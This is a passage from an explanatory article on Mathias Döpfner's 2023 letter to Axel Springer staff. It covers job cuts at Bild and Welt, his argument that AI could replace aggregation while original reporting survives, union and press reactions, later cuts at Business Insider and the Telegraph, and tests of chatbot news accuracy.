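# Mathias Döpfner's February 2023 letter to Axel Springer staff on AI and journalism

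## What the letter said and how its argument runs

On 28 February 2023, Mathias Döpfner, the chief executive of the German publisher Axel Springer, sent a letter to staff. He announced job cuts at two of the company's newspapers, Bild and Welt, and warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could either improve independent journalism or replace it. He argued that only publishers that made the best original content would survive. People still disagree about whether AI was the real reason for the cuts and whether original reporting protects a publisher.

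Axel Springer, Germany's largest publisher, owns the mass-market tabloid Bild and the broadsheet Welt. By 2023 it also owned the American political news outlet Politico and, as Daniel reported in *The CEO of one of the world's biggest media companies* (2023), 88% of the business news site Insider. It employed about 18,000 people worldwide, including some 3,400 journalists, a growing share of whom worked in the United States. The staff figures come from the German news agency dpa, as cited in the trade magazine W&V's article *Axel Springer kündigt Stellenabbau bei "Bild" und "Welt" an*.

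Döpfner, a former music journalist, was 60 when he sent the letter. Rusbridger's critical profile, *Mathias Döpfner* (2026), describes a chief executive with "unchallenged dominance of the company", so staff had good reason to read the letter as settled policy. Döpfner still held the post in September 2026, after more than two decades (Knauth, *Springer-Chef Döpfner über Medien*, 2026). Axel Springer completed its £575 million purchase of the British Telegraph in June 2026 (Tobitt, *Axel Springer promises 'AI-powered transformation' as it completes Telegraph deal*, 2026).

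The letter went out three months after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model, which is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. ChatGPT had gained 100 million users in just over two months, and Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI and added the technology to its search engine, Bing. Newsrooms already used some automation. Daniel points out that the Bloomberg and Reuters newswires had for years used software to pick financial figures out of company reports and publish them, and that Döpfner did not mention those systems in the letter. Unlike them, ChatGPT could write whole paragraphs on almost any subject.

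No outlet appears to have published the letter in full, so the public knows it from excerpts in the reports of news organisations that had a copy. The news agency AFP had seen it, according to AFP's *Germany's biggest publisher warns AI could 'replace' journalism* (2023), and so had dpa. CNN also received the text, which Cooban (2023) calls a memo in *The owner of Insider and Politico tells journalists*. The fullest account in English, DW's *Axel Springer to cut jobs, warns AI could replace journalism* (2023), draws on the two agencies. AFP and CNN quoted the best-known sentence in identical English, so the company may have circulated an English version alongside the German. Their paraphrases differ a little on other points. For example, AFP wrote that journalists would still have to work out the "true motives" behind events, while CNN referred to people's motives.

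### The plan for Bild and Welt

Döpfner's goal was for Axel Springer to become "digital only", meaning that it would stop printing newspapers and publish only online. He had already told dpa about this goal in an interview on 23 January, five weeks earlier, as the paper industry trade publication EUWID reported in *Axel Springer to stop printing newspapers*. In the letter, he allowed "a few more years" for the switch. Measured by revenue, the group had already made most of the switch, since about 85% of its sales came from digital business.

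Döpfner wrote that earnings in the German media business ("im deutschen Mediengeschäft") had to improve by around €100 million over the next three years, through higher revenue as well as lower costs. Some shorter accounts left out the restriction to Germany and gave the €100 million as a goal for the company's earnings in general. Döpfner's first priority for Bild was reach, the size of the audience, while for Welt it was digital subscriptions that readers pay well for and keep. The German wording in W&V makes this distinction clear, whereas DW gives subscriptions as the aim for both papers. The distinction matters for the argument about AI because audiences and subscribers bring in money in different ways.

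Döpfner expected significant job losses in production, layout, proofreading and administration, but gave no number. The company would hire while cutting jobs. It would offer voluntary severance and try to avoid compulsory redundancies, and he promised to act with "a sense of fairness and humanity".

Döpfner exempted reporters, authors and specialist editors, whom he called the "journalistic core", and promised to invest in this group instead of shrinking it. He immediately added that this was not a job guarantee and that the company would part with editorial staff whose profiles no longer matched the skills it needed. The company was thus committed to keeping this kind of work, but individual reporters could still lose their jobs. The trade union Verdi rejected the whole plan as economically unnecessary.

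### The letter and the company statement

Axel Springer published an account of the plan on its website the same day. Much of it matches the letter, including the digital-only goal, the €100 million, the exemption for reporters and the warning that the exemption guaranteed nobody a job. It also describes organisational changes, which MediaPost's *Axel Springer CEO Eyes Digital-Only, Warns AI Could Replace Journalism* summarised as a more decentralised structure, a marketing unit to support both brands, and job cuts mostly in central functions. In the statement, Döpfner added that print was "still profitable today" and that readers and advertisers could not yet do without it.

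The letter and the public statement differ in tone on AI. Döpfner told staff that the technology could make independent journalism "better than it ever was – or simply replace it", a line missing from the statement. MediaPost's article otherwise follows the statement but takes this line from The Guardian's report on the letter. In the statement, Döpfner suggested that AI and automation could make journalism "even more crucial than before", according to The Decoder's *Axel Springer announces first AI-related layoffs* (2023).

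The two versions are consistent, since Döpfner also assured staff that exclusive and attractive content "remains irreplaceable". Both also include the sentence "Only those who create the best original content will survive." But the statement leaves out the warning of replacement that made the reassurance meaningful. The audience is the most likely reason, since such a warning might spur a newsroom to change but would do little for advertisers or subscribers.

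The statement is also the best source for the distinction between "journalistic creation" and "journalistic production", on which the argument depends. Döpfner uses the first term for finding and making exclusive content, such as investigations, scoops and commentary, and the second for turning that content into a publication, including layout and proofreading. He wrote that creation was becoming "the core of what we do", while production was turning into "a by-product, more and more technically supported and automated". The passage was probably in the letter too, since Daniel quotes a sentence from the same paragraph as part of the message to staff.

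### The argument about AI

Döpfner's argument starts with aggregation, the collecting and summarising of information that others have published. He predicted that computers would soon do this better than human journalists, and wrote that tools like ChatGPT promised a "revolution" in information. Much daily news work is aggregation, such as rewriting an agency report, summing up what a rival has found, or compiling the background to a running story. A language model can turn existing text into new text faster and more cheaply than a newsroom can. Once any search engine or chatbot can supply such a summary, readers have little reason to visit a particular newspaper for one, and even less reason to pay.

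The next part of the argument concerns production. Few readers choose a newspaper for its proofreading, although they may well notice when it is bad. If software can lay out pages and correct copy, every publisher can have these services at low cost and none gains an advantage from them, so it makes sense to automate them and spend the money elsewhere. Döpfner openly drew this conclusion in the statement, saying that the change to production "means a reorganization of newsrooms and shifting of staff and costs".

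The letter listed the work that Döpfner thought machines could not do: exclusive news, investigative journalism, original commentary, personality-driven features and entertainment coverage. It also left it to journalists to discover "true motives". A fact that someone wants to hide is in no published text, so a system that works from published text cannot summarise it. A person has to win the trust of a source, get hold of a document or be in the room. In an interview with CNN later in 2023, Döpfner defined news as finding out "something that was not supposed to be found out". This argument does not cover commentary or personality-driven features. A language model can imitate an opinion column in seconds, so if readers go on paying for columns, it will be because they care who wrote them.

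From this Döpfner concluded that only the makers of the best original content would survive. The conclusion also explains how AI could "replace" journalism even though the central part of journalism was "irreplaceable". Machines can take over the business of a publisher that mainly rewrites and packages other people's news, while a publisher that does its own reporting can use the same machines to do it more cheaply.

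Döpfner made the argument most persuasively in the interview, where he said how the savings should be used. In MediaPost's *Axel Springer CEO Sees AI As A Friend, Not An Enemy*, he proposes to "delegate the boring stuff of our business", which included translation, technical production and some aggregation, so that journalists could concentrate on investigating and on describing what they see. AI would also make new products affordable. He added that using AI only to save costs would be a big mistake. By this argument, a publisher that cuts its production desk has to spend the savings on more reporting, or it will have the same original content as before and fewer people to publish it.

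Döpfner concludes that "only those who create the best original content will survive." This makes original content necessary for survival but leaves open whether it is enough. The word "best" also implies that some publishers with original work will lose to others with better work.

Döpfner's warning of an "existential" threat concerned the survival of publishing companies, or in the words of the statement a publishing house's "future viability", rather than the survival of humanity, which is what the term usually refers to in debates about AI safety. The warning also applied to Axel Springer's own newspapers Bild and Welt. Döpfner had said in February that their continued existence was in question without radical change, according to The Irish Times' *German tabloid Bild cuts 200 staff and embraces AI* (2023).

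### Two assumptions

The argument works only if a publisher can automate production without damaging creation. This is plausible for layout but less so for checking. In the CNN interview, Döpfner counted fact-checking among the dull tasks to hand over to machines, yet in an investigation, checking is a large part of finding out whether the story is true. A proofreader who queries a name or a date may be correcting either the text or the reporting. Aggregation can also be part of creation, because a reporter usually has to know what others have published before noticing what is missing.

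The company's own plans show that the line between creation and production can move. The cuts announced in February 2023 fell on production and administration. By June, The Irish Times reported, a spokesman listed editors and picture editors, along with layout staff and proofreaders, among those whose functions would "no longer exist in their current form". Döpfner later told an all-staff meeting that employees need never explain why they had used AI and "only have to explain if you didn't". MediaPost's *Axel Springer Tells Staff They Only Have To Explain* mentions no exception for creative work. In June 2026 Döpfner defended the use of AI to write political texts and criticised the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung for deleting one piece, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Döpfner verteidigt KI-Gebrauch in politischen Texten* (2026). Writing a political text seems to count as creation under the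 2023 definition. The distinction still holds if the idea is creation and the wording is production, but then writing itself is among the work that machines take over, and the protected core is much smaller than "reporters, authors and specialist editors".

Döpfner's argument also assumes that someone will pay for the work machines cannot do. But an investigation may take months and find few buyers, even if it would be hard for a machine to repeat. His premise that computers will aggregate information better than people creates another problem. Once an exclusive story is published, a search engine or chatbot can put its main finding into an AI summary, an answer written from published pages, and the reader may never open the article whose revenue funds the reporting. The better machines become at aggregation, the less time a publisher has to earn money from a scoop.

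How much this harms a newspaper depends on how it makes money. Subscribers may pay for a paper they trust even when the headline facts are available elsewhere, so Welt, which emphasizes lasting subscriptions, has some protection. Bild is more exposed because Döpfner had made reach its first priority, and reach depends on people opening the page.

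## How the press, unions and commentators responded

The letter made international news within a day, mostly because of its line that AI could improve independent journalism or "simply replace it". English-language outlets based their headlines on the possibility of replacement, and the German trade press led with the job cuts. Over the following month, the trade union Verdi argued with Döpfner about jobs and profits, while most commentators abroad argued about AI.

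### The headlines and the letter

Some headlines stayed close to Döpfner's wording. AFP put "replace" in quotation marks, and both DW and MediaPost wrote that AI "could replace journalism". The Jakarta Post in Indonesia and the news site MalaysiaNow (2023) also ran AFP's report. These headlines left out the hopeful half of his sentence but were otherwise accurate.

Döpfner wrote that AI could replace "journalism". The Guardian changed this to "journalists", and so did *Axel Springer CEO Mathias Doepfner says journalists could be replaced by AI* (2023), on Harvard's news-industry site Nieman Lab. The change is a fair inference about staff who mainly rewrite other people's news, but a poor description of his view of investigative reporters.

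Fortune ran Daniel's article, *The CEO of one of the world's biggest media companies just said* (2023), under a headline saying that AI "is making some journalists obsolete as he plans staff cuts". The headline presented Döpfner's forecast as something already happening and linked it to the cuts, which fell mainly on production and administration. The article itself referred to "many journalists' positions" rather than "some". Fortune seems to have inferred "many" from Döpfner's prediction about aggregation, since the published excerpts don't estimate how many journalists AI would displace.

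CNN's headline went further, putting "AI is coming for your jobs" after a colon as though Döpfner had said it to his journalists. Cooban began the article more cautiously, writing that AI "could steal their jobs", and noted near the end that reporters and specialist editors were not currently a target. The American site Breitbart wrote of "most" journalism jobs, which nothing in the known text of the letter supports.

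The headlines were better supported than the articles beneath them showed. CNN and Fortune both reported that the cuts spared journalistic staff for the time being, but left out Döpfner's warning that this was no job guarantee. Layout staff and proofreaders also work in newsrooms. In the company statement, Axel Springer (2023) said that newsroom savings would come mainly from production and from functions that modern technology would make leaner or "completely redundant". Technology was therefore one stated reason for cutting some newsroom jobs, and a headline about proofreaders would have been accurate, though it would probably have drawn fewer readers.

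W&V, which ran a dpa text, opened with the job cuts and did not mention AI. It attributed the cuts to a strategy project that had been reviewing the German media business since the autumn. Since dpa had the letter, either the agency left out the AI passages or W&V removed them. DW drew on both dpa and AFP. Its sentences about AI match AFP's almost word for word, which suggests that AFP supplied that part and dpa the part about jobs. CNN, working from the same letter, reported a threat from AI where W&V reported a restructuring, but one trade article cannot represent the whole German press.

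W&V also exaggerated by printing the word "Kündigungswelle" (wave of dismissals) above its headline, although Döpfner hoped to avoid compulsory redundancies.

### Verdi's criticism

Christoph Schmitz, the member of Verdi's national board responsible for media, responded on the day of the letter. DW quoted him as saying that Axel Springer was acting "without economic necessity and with a view to exaggerated profit expectations", and against journalistic diversity in its own publishing house. The company's 2022 results supported his criticism, with revenue of about €3.9 billion and profit of about €750 million. Döpfner had told dpa that revenue, excluding acquisitions, had grown by a double-digit percentage for the second year running, which the company had not managed in four decades.

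Matthias von Fintel, a Verdi spokesman, made the fuller argument in March in an interview with the left-wing weekly Jungle World (Winter 2023, *»Zeugt nicht von verlegerischem Ehrgeiz«*). Asked what the plan was about, he mentioned the move from print to digital and the staff that digital journalism needs, but he gave more weight to the American investment firm KKR, a shareholder since 2019 that has to earn high returns for its own clients. He argued that an ordinary publisher might be content with the profits Axel Springer already made, but an investor like KKR would want more, and the company could raise profits by spending less on journalism.

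Von Fintel added that Axel Springer and Bertelsmann, another German media group then cutting magazine jobs, both earned higher returns than are usual in retail or manufacturing. Axel Springer's digital business also had fairly low costs and was gaining subscribers.

Winter put the company's case to von Fintel, which was that Axel Springer wanted to avoid future losses in print and was not claiming to be making losses already. Von Fintel conceded that printed newspapers would matter less and less, and said Verdi had long urged publishers to give away less online. But he complained that Döpfner surrounded the strategy with "Wortwolken" (clouds of words), such as digitalisation and AI, when the decision was essentially to make journalism with fewer people. This is a good point about editors, because the decline of print does not determine how many people should report and edit. It is weaker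 about layout, since some of that work disappears along with the printed page.

He also doubted that a smaller staff could do the same work. He said staffing in the industry had fallen by 25% over 20 years and publishers were commissioning much less from freelancers, so specialist journalists were leaving for public relations or event management. Döpfner had exempted specialist editors from the cuts, but the published excerpts contain no promise to freelancers.

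Von Fintel's suspicion about AI fits the business climate of early 2023. BuzzFeed's depressed share price had soared after it announced that it would create content with AI, and mentions of AI on corporate earnings calls were up 77% on a year earlier, according to Fortune. Executives had reason to talk about AI regardless of their plans for it. Axel Springer had delisted in 2020 and had no share price to lift, although Döpfner was considering listing its classified advertising business.

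On economic necessity, Döpfner wrote that earnings had to improve for the German business to remain successful, and the company statement added that publishers of independent and critical journalism "must also demonstrate economic success". These statements explain why a publisher needs profits but not why it needed another €100 million. On the number of staff, management said it was not trying to remove "a certain predefined number of positions". On diversity, the closest reply was the promise to run Bild and Welt as more independent units and to invest first in journalistic quality.

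Neither the statement nor the published excerpts mention KKR. The firm held 35.6% of the company, according to *Why Axel Springer is emigrating* in the media-business newsletter Flashes & Flames. Hautsch (2023) later pointed out in *Egal ob Verlust oder Gewinn*, an article for Verdi's media magazine, that Philipp Freise, KKR's co-head for Europe, chaired Axel Springer's supervisory board. KKR could therefore press for higher returns, but this does not show that it asked for these cuts. Döpfner owned 22% of the company and also stood to gain from higher profits.

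Verdi was the only union to feature prominently in these weeks. The German Journalists' Association (DJV) does not appear to have commented publicly on the letter in February or March. *Germany*, a report by the Independent Journalists' Association of Serbia (NUNS), quotes the DJV's chairman, Frank Überall, demanding that there be no layoffs, but he was responding to the cuts at Bild in June.

Axel Springer's own journalists seem to have been equally quiet in public. Their elected representatives were involved, because the company said it was close to signing the voluntary redundancy programme with the Group Works Council. Staff may have preferred to wait for the programme's terms.

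### Trade commentators

The Publisher Newsletter's *Thursday 2nd March* (2023) asked when "this AI fever dream" would stop. It complained mainly about "headline nonsense", though its own headline used the phrase "journalists could be replaced by AI". The newsletter accepted that AI would help publishers process information in bulk and would probably lead to job losses, but denied that it would replace journalists. It argued that the real story was Döpfner's line about the best original content.

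The newsletter and Döpfner differed little on substance. Both expected machines to take over supporting work and people to go on reporting. But the newsletter read his line about survival as reassurance, although the line is also a threat to journalists at every other publisher, even if no machine can do their work.

Flashes & Flames took the warning about AI more seriously. It did not dispute Döpfner's view that publishers must face the technology and that reporters should concentrate on investigations and long articles. But it found it "slightly incongruous" to hear about AI and redundancies from a chief executive who was also reporting a 15% rise in revenue and record earnings. It described the €750 million as EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), whereas dpa had presented the same sum as the bottom line. If Flashes & Flames was right, the owners had less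 left over than Verdi's argument suggests.

The newsletter then gave an explanation in which AI played only a small part. Döpfner was in the United States that week to announce a new headquarters in New York, and the group had hired 400 journalists for its American newsrooms in little more than a year. In Germany, Bild's sales had fallen from a peak of five million copies to about one million, its television channel had been an expensive failure, and the revenues of both newspapers were still falling. Up to 300 German jobs might go. On this account, the company was moving its money to where it expected growth, so the group could break records even as two of its newspapers shrank.

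Flashes & Flames also wondered whether even the strong results fell short of what KKR and Axel Springer had projected when they took the company private. That would help Verdi's case, but the newsletter admitted it was only guessing.

Its reading of Döpfner's comments on AI is less convincing. It took him to be implying that political and business news held the lasting value and that AI might disrupt almost everything else. But in the letter he listed entertainment coverage and personality-driven features among the things becoming more important, and Bild publishes plenty of both. The company statement also set growth targets for Germany, including more than 20 million digital visits a day for Bild by 2026.

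### Whether text prediction can do journalism

On 27 March, The Christian Science Monitor used the letter to open a wider discussion in *Journalists and AI*. Unlike W&V, the Monitor presented AI as perhaps the most significant part of the announcement, and wrote that Axel Springer was restructuring for a future dominated by tools such as ChatGPT. It then asked what a system that writes by predicting likely words could contribute to a profession whose purpose is to inform people accurately.

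Jenna Burrell, director of research at the New York institute Data & Society, answered that chatbots sound authoritative but offer "statistical prediction", which is "not actually knowledge generation". A journalist compares what people say with what they do and with other facts, whereas a chatbot picks a probable next word. Predicting words does not guarantee truth, but a system that does it can still be right most of the time, so how often chatbots get the news right has to be measured.

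The Monitor cited an early example from CNET, a technology site that began using AI to write articles in November 2022. In January, CNET had to correct basic math errors in one of them, a piece on compound interest. The example was a fair warning to editors in 2023, but it is weak evidence about later systems.

Nic Newman of the Reuters Institute, a research centre for journalism, shared the worry about errors but expected the tools to improve. He thought publishers would train systems on their own archives of already-checked material and come to trust those systems for timelines, background pieces and summaries. He also thought AI could help find story ideas and tailor news to individual readers, and he wanted publishers to label what it had produced. The Associated Press, an American news agency, had already been generating company earnings stories automatically for nearly a decade.

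Tomas Chamorro, a professor of business psychology at University College London, made a commercial argument close to Döpfner's. He compared cheap information to fast food, saying that the spread of fast food had also increased the number of healthier, more expensive alternatives. He argued that journalists who served people's "thirst and need for truth" would likewise find a market. The comparison assumes that readers can tell the difference in quality, which is harder with confident but false writing than with food.

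All three experts, like Döpfner, saw a large role for people. Burrell was "not too worried" about the tools so long as newsrooms kept up fact-checking and investigative reporting. She disagreed with Döpfner about what using them would require, arguing that everything an AI system produces must be checked by someone who already knows the subject. Döpfner planned to cut proofreaders, and in the published excerpts of his letter he does not say who would catch the AI's mistakes.

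## Whether AI was the reason for the job cuts at Axel Springer

Matthias von Fintel of Verdi suspected that AI was mainly a pretext for the cuts at Bild and Welt, and the cuts do largely make sense without it. Both papers had been losing print readers for many years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Axel Springer had other reasons to want more profit from them. But in June 2023 Bild's managers told staff in writing that AI would take over some of their work. The company then denied that the cuts had anything to do with AI.

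### Profits and print sales

Axel Springer was in good financial health when Döpfner sent the letter, so Verdi was right that the group did not need the cuts to survive. The €100 million improvement he wanted was about 13% of the group's 2022 earnings of €750 million, which may have been profit or EBITDA, and less than 3% of its revenue.

The target covered only the German media business, but much of the group's money came from elsewhere. More than 95% of profit came from digital business, which included the job-advertising site StepStone as well as news websites. In December 2022 Döpfner said StepStone's growth and profitability had "compensated for other areas that were less profitable" (Euronews, 2022). He blamed those areas' weakness on falling advertising and the general economy.

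If the 95% applies to the €750 million, print earned less than €38 million. A €100 million improvement is large compared with that. But Bild and Welt also made money online, so the print figure understates what the German newspapers earned.

Profits from job advertisements can support a group's newspapers, but Döpfner was already planning to separate the two businesses. Flashes & Flames suggested that this might be a way to buy out KKR. The company announced a split in September 2024. According to mediadb.eu's *The 10 Largest German Media and Knowledge Groups 2023* (2024), KKR and the Canadian investor CPP Investments would take majority control of the classifieds, while Döpfner and Friede Springer, the founder's widow, would keep the news brands. Because the newspapers were about to lose the support of the classifieds' profits, they had to earn more by themselves, with or without AI.

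Print sales of Axel Springer's newspapers were also falling fast. Bild and the Berlin tabloid B.Z. together sold about 1.1 million copies in 2022, half as many as ten years earlier, according to Hartung's *Regionale Tageszeitungen stehen unter doppeltem Druck*. Welt sold about 88,800 copies in the last quarter of 2022, down by some 111,000, or more than half, from the same quarter of 2014. Other German publishers had the same problem. The combined circulation of the country's daily newspapers fell from 27.3 million in 1991 to about 12.3 million in 2021.

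Hartung attributes the cuts Döpfner announced to these falling sales. Almost all of the decline came before ChatGPT, so generative AI cannot have caused it. The decline also explains some of the production job losses, regardless of AI. The Irish Times reported that Bild had more than 600,000 paying app users by June 2023, and serving them requires no print layout. AI could still have changed managers' view of how many production staff they could do without.

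### The June 2023 email and the denial

Bild announced in June 2023 that it would cut about 200 jobs. Fortune, citing CNN, put the paper's workforce at 1,000, which makes the loss one job in five, but The Irish Times wrote of nearly a third. The higher figure may have come from the share of regional editions that Bild was closing, which was a third.

Bild would cut its regional editions from 18 to 12. It would close six regional offices, including those in Düsseldorf, Cologne and Dresden, and remove the senior managers from the others. Head office in Berlin would manage production of the remaining editions. "This sounds brutal and it is," the editor-in-chief, Marion Horn, told a staff meeting.

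Managers told staff in an email on 19 June that Bild would part with colleagues whose tasks AI or digital processes would replace. They wrote that the roles of editorial directors, page editors, proofreaders, secretaries and photo editors would "no longer exist as they do today" (translated in DW's *AI*, 2023).

English versions of the email differ on whether AI or automation had already replaced the tasks. In DW's version, AI or digital processes "will" replace them, and in The Irish Times' version, they "can". Fortune, which relied on the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, reported that AI or automated processes already performed them.

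Other passages suggest that most of this was still to come. The Decoder reported on excerpts that Anton Rainer, a journalist at Der Spiegel, had posted on Twitter. In them, managers expected AI to replace the print "CVD", the duty editor who oversees the making of each issue, and wrote that AI would "very soon" be able to do the whole layout of the printed newspaper. So AI could not yet do the layout when Bild told the people doing it that they would have to leave. The Decoder's example of AI already in use in Axel Springer's newsrooms was software that only suggested headlines likely to do well in search engines.

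The email also covered departures unrelated to AI. It referred to "AI and/or processes", so a job could be cut because of an ordinary publishing system or because the work had moved to Berlin. Managers would also part with people whose current skills did not fit the new organisation.

Axel Springer said in a statement reported by NUNS that the cuts were in no way related to AI and were part of a restructuring of its regional newspapers. A Bild spokesperson told CNN much the same, but added that AI would save editors and reporters time.

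The email is good evidence of what managers expected and intended, because they had to tell the people affected which jobs were at risk, but it is poor evidence that AI was doing any of those jobs. Managers also had a motive to mention AI, since staff may accept a cut more readily if they think technology makes it unavoidable. In public, the company had a motive to play down AI's role, because headlines about robots replacing journalists could damage readers' trust in a newspaper. It issued the denial only after such headlines had appeared.

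The denial is believable for the regional closures, because shutting an office in Dresden and dropping an edition saves money with or without AI. It is much less believable for proofreaders and page editors, because written statements from managers had linked their functions to AI.

The denial and the email can be reconciled if the 200 jobs were mainly regional and the replacement of production roles was a separate, later step. This is possible because, even at a generous estimate of €100,000 a year per job, cutting 200 jobs would save €20 million, a fifth of the target, and the company would still have needed higher revenue or further cuts to make up the rest. But the reports of the denial do not mention a second step, and the email did not support a denial as strong as "in no way".

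The two German journalists' unions responded to different parts of the news. Frank Überall of the DJV made an argument that hardly depended on AI. He called Bild the group's "cash cow" and "profit earner", and argued that less regional reporting would mean a poorer service and so fewer readers. His point also counts against Döpfner's own plan. The letter promised to protect journalistic creation, which includes local reporting, and closing regional offices is hard to present as a cut to production alone.

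Christoph Schmitz of Verdi took the talk of AI at face value and replied that it could not replace human creativity or journalistic responsibility. He also said digital journalism needed more editorial staff because it had more channels to fill. The European Federation of Journalists supported both unions' call for no journalist to be dismissed.

### What Döpfner said afterwards

Döpfner's remarks about AI and jobs changed with the audience. Shortly before the June 2023 email, he told staff in an internal podcast that he was building a team to invest in and buy AI companies, and that he was especially interested in technology that could disrupt Axel Springer's own business. "If somebody wants to kill journalism, OK," he said, adding that journalists should then understand how and do it themselves. The remark fits the letter's warning that AI might replace journalism, and it suggests that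 the company saw some link between AI and its staffing.

In September 2023 Döpfner told CNN that AI was a "potential friend" of journalism, and in 2024 he said that it was not taking journalists' jobs. That can be true while proofreaders and layout staff lose theirs, but only if "journalist" means someone who reports or writes, a definition that Bild's page editors and photo editors would probably reject.

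In July 2025, Döpfner made it a rule that staff had to explain themselves only when they had not used AI. The rule does not show that the company needed fewer people, because staff who work faster may produce more.

When Axel Springer agreed to buy the Telegraph in March 2026, RTÉ's *Germany's Axel Springer swoops for The Telegraph* reported that the company had announced job cuts in recent years and had attributed them partly to AI making roles such as proofreading obsolete. This matches what the company told its staff in the email, but not its 2023 denial.

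### Business Insider and the Telegraph

Later cuts outside Germany show other ways AI can be connected with lost jobs. In May 2025 Business Insider, the American site that Axel Springer owns, cut about 21% of its staff. Its chief executive, Barbara Peng, told employees that the business had to be able to withstand steep falls in traffic beyond its control. The site was also dropping most of its shopping coverage, which relied on search engines. In the same message, Peng promised a much greater commitment to AI and said that more than 70% of employees already used ChatGPT regularly.

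Peng gave lost traffic as the main reason for the cuts and presented AI as part of the plan for the staff who stayed. But AI may also have contributed to the cuts if AI summaries in search results caused some of the lost traffic. AI can lead to job losses this way even if it can't do journalists' work, because it reduces the visits that fund that work.

The Telegraph has the same problem in one part of its business. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Axel Springer gave Telegraph £7m loan months before takeover* that revenue connected with its travel and other lifestyle journalism fell by 20% in 2025, which the newspaper blamed on Google's AI summaries. Total revenue fell by 2% to £273.2 million as print shrank, while digital subscription revenue grew by 8%, a familiar pattern for newspapers. The group made a pre-tax loss of £3.9 million, which Tobitt attributes to the cost of the long sale process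 and a write-down on a magazine company. Cash was short enough that Axel Springer lent the group £7 million before the takeover was complete.

Axel Springer promised investment when it bought the paper. Tobitt reported that on completing the purchase in June 2026, it appointed Carolin Hulshoff Pol, who had run Welt and then Bild, as chief executive. Less than four months later, she and the editor-in-chief, Chris Evans, told staff about a restructuring that would cut up to 100 jobs.

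Hulshoff Pol gave several reasons for the job cuts at the Telegraph. In a memo quoted by Brooker (2026), in *Telegraph cuts up to 100 jobs as it targets being 'global, AI-powered'*, she wrote that the paper had been unable to invest and adapt during three years without a settled owner. Staff also heard that it needed faster decisions and a simpler organisation, and that it would look for growth abroad and for revenue from video, audio, puzzles and events. Katz (2026), in *Axel Springer to Cut 100 Telegraph Jobs in AI Overhaul*, also reported the ambition that made the headlines, which was to turn the Telegraph into a "global, AI-powered premium media and intelligence business".

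The published excerpts of the Telegraph memo describe AI as part of the future product. Managers would use it, along with data and other technology, to "reinvent the reader experience". The excerpts do not name a task that AI would take over from the people leaving. In this respect the memo is weaker evidence than the Bild email that automation explains the cuts, even though AI is more prominent in the headline.

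The choice of desks supports the same conclusion. The New World's *Brexiteers are leaving the Telegraph* (2026) reports that managers planned to merge the comment team with features and lifestyle and to reduce culture, fashion and sport. The article is a gossipy diary column in a pro-European weekly, written with obvious pleasure at the news, so its list of departures deserves some caution.

A week later, however, the economics columnist Liam Halligan wrote publicly about losing his place. According to The New World's *Right fears 'Communist takeover of Europe'... as Allison Pearson leaves the Telegraph* (2026), the columnist Allison Pearson was negotiating her exit. The New World called such people "super-expensive marquee writers", which suggests that the owner, having just paid £575 million, wanted to save on large salaries.

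These columnists are also the people staff would have thought safest after reading the 2023 letter, because Döpfner had counted commentary and personality-driven features as work for humans. He may think that these columnists were not the best, but the cuts at the Telegraph went well beyond journalistic production.

The sequence also weakens von Fintel's argument that KKR's need for high returns led to the 2023 cuts. By October 2026 KKR had left the media business, and Axel Springer, controlled by Döpfner and Friede Springer, was cutting jobs at a newspaper it had owned for less than four months. KKR may still have pressed for the earlier cuts, but Axel Springer evidently did not need pressure from an outside investor to cut jobs.

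### How to tell automation from cost-cutting

Newsrooms cut jobs every year for reasons that have little to do with AI. The trade publication Press Gazette counted about 6,000 journalism job cuts in the United Kingdom and the United States in 2023, at least 3,875 in 2024 and about 3,400 in 2025 (Tobitt, 2026, *Journalism job cuts in 2026 tracked*). The total fell while language models improved greatly, so automation was not yet increasing announced cuts overall. The count would miss cases where a publisher automates a job and does not replace the person who leaves.

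Any test of whether AI caused the cuts would have to start with headcount by role. If AI was the reason at Bild, the number of proofreaders and layout staff should have fallen much faster than the number of reporters, including at head office and on the editions that survived. If Bild was mainly saving money, the losses should be concentrated in the closed offices and editions, and should include reporters. Totals for the whole group would not be enough, because hiring in the United States could hide a decline in Berlin.

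Judging whether AI caused the job cuts also requires knowing what happened to the tasks. A hypothetical halving of Bild's proofreading staff between 2022 and 2025 would be automation if software was checking a similar amount of text to a similar standard. It would be ordinary cost-cutting if the paper published fewer pages, passed the checking to reporters or accepted more mistakes. Moving the production of 12 editions to Berlin would also reduce the number of people needed, but by centralising the work.

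The timing of the cuts can also help show whether AI was the reason. Layout staff who left in 2023 did so before any system could lay out the paper, so at most they lost their jobs because of a forecast about AI. If that forecast was sincere, AI was a real reason for the decision, but those jobs should not be counted as work that AI had taken over.

In 2026 the broadcaster GB News proposed to cut around a third of its staff after developing what it called "groundbreaking" automated workflows. Because GB News was describing existing systems, staff and outsiders can in principle check which tasks those systems perform. They cannot check the statements by Axel Springer's managers in the same way, because those were a prediction in 2023 and an ambition in 2026.

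There seems to be no public breakdown by role of the 200 jobs at Bild. Editor and Publisher's *Telegraph faces reported job cuts as owner pursues AI-driven overhaul* reported that consultation at the Telegraph was still under way in late October 2026 and that the number of newsroom jobs at risk was not settled. The journalists' union, the NUJ, was discussing the scale and impact of the cuts with management.

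According to its accounts, the Telegraph employed an average of 1,286 people in 2025, including 861 in editorial and production, up from 792 in 2024. If all 100 cuts fell on that group, it would lose more than a tenth of its staff and be smaller than it was in 2024. But the accounts combine editorial and production staff, so next year's accounts will not show whether the Telegraph lost writers or the people who prepare their work for publication.

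## Whether machines aggregate news better and whether original work protects publishers

Döpfner's advice to publishers depended on two forecasts. He expected computers to become better than journalists at aggregating information, and only the makers of the best original content to survive. Researchers have since tested chatbots on the news many times. They can't test publishers' survival in the same way, so the evidence on the second forecast comes from clicks, search traffic and what readers will pay for.

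### How well AI aggregates news

Machines aggregate news faster and at lower cost than journalists do. A chatbot can summarise a running story in seconds, at any hour, and then answer the reader's questions about it. In a survey for the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 39% of people who used chatbots for news gave speed as a reason.

Accuracy is harder to judge. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. They asked each assistant the same 30 questions, such as how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, and told it to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025)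 reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem.

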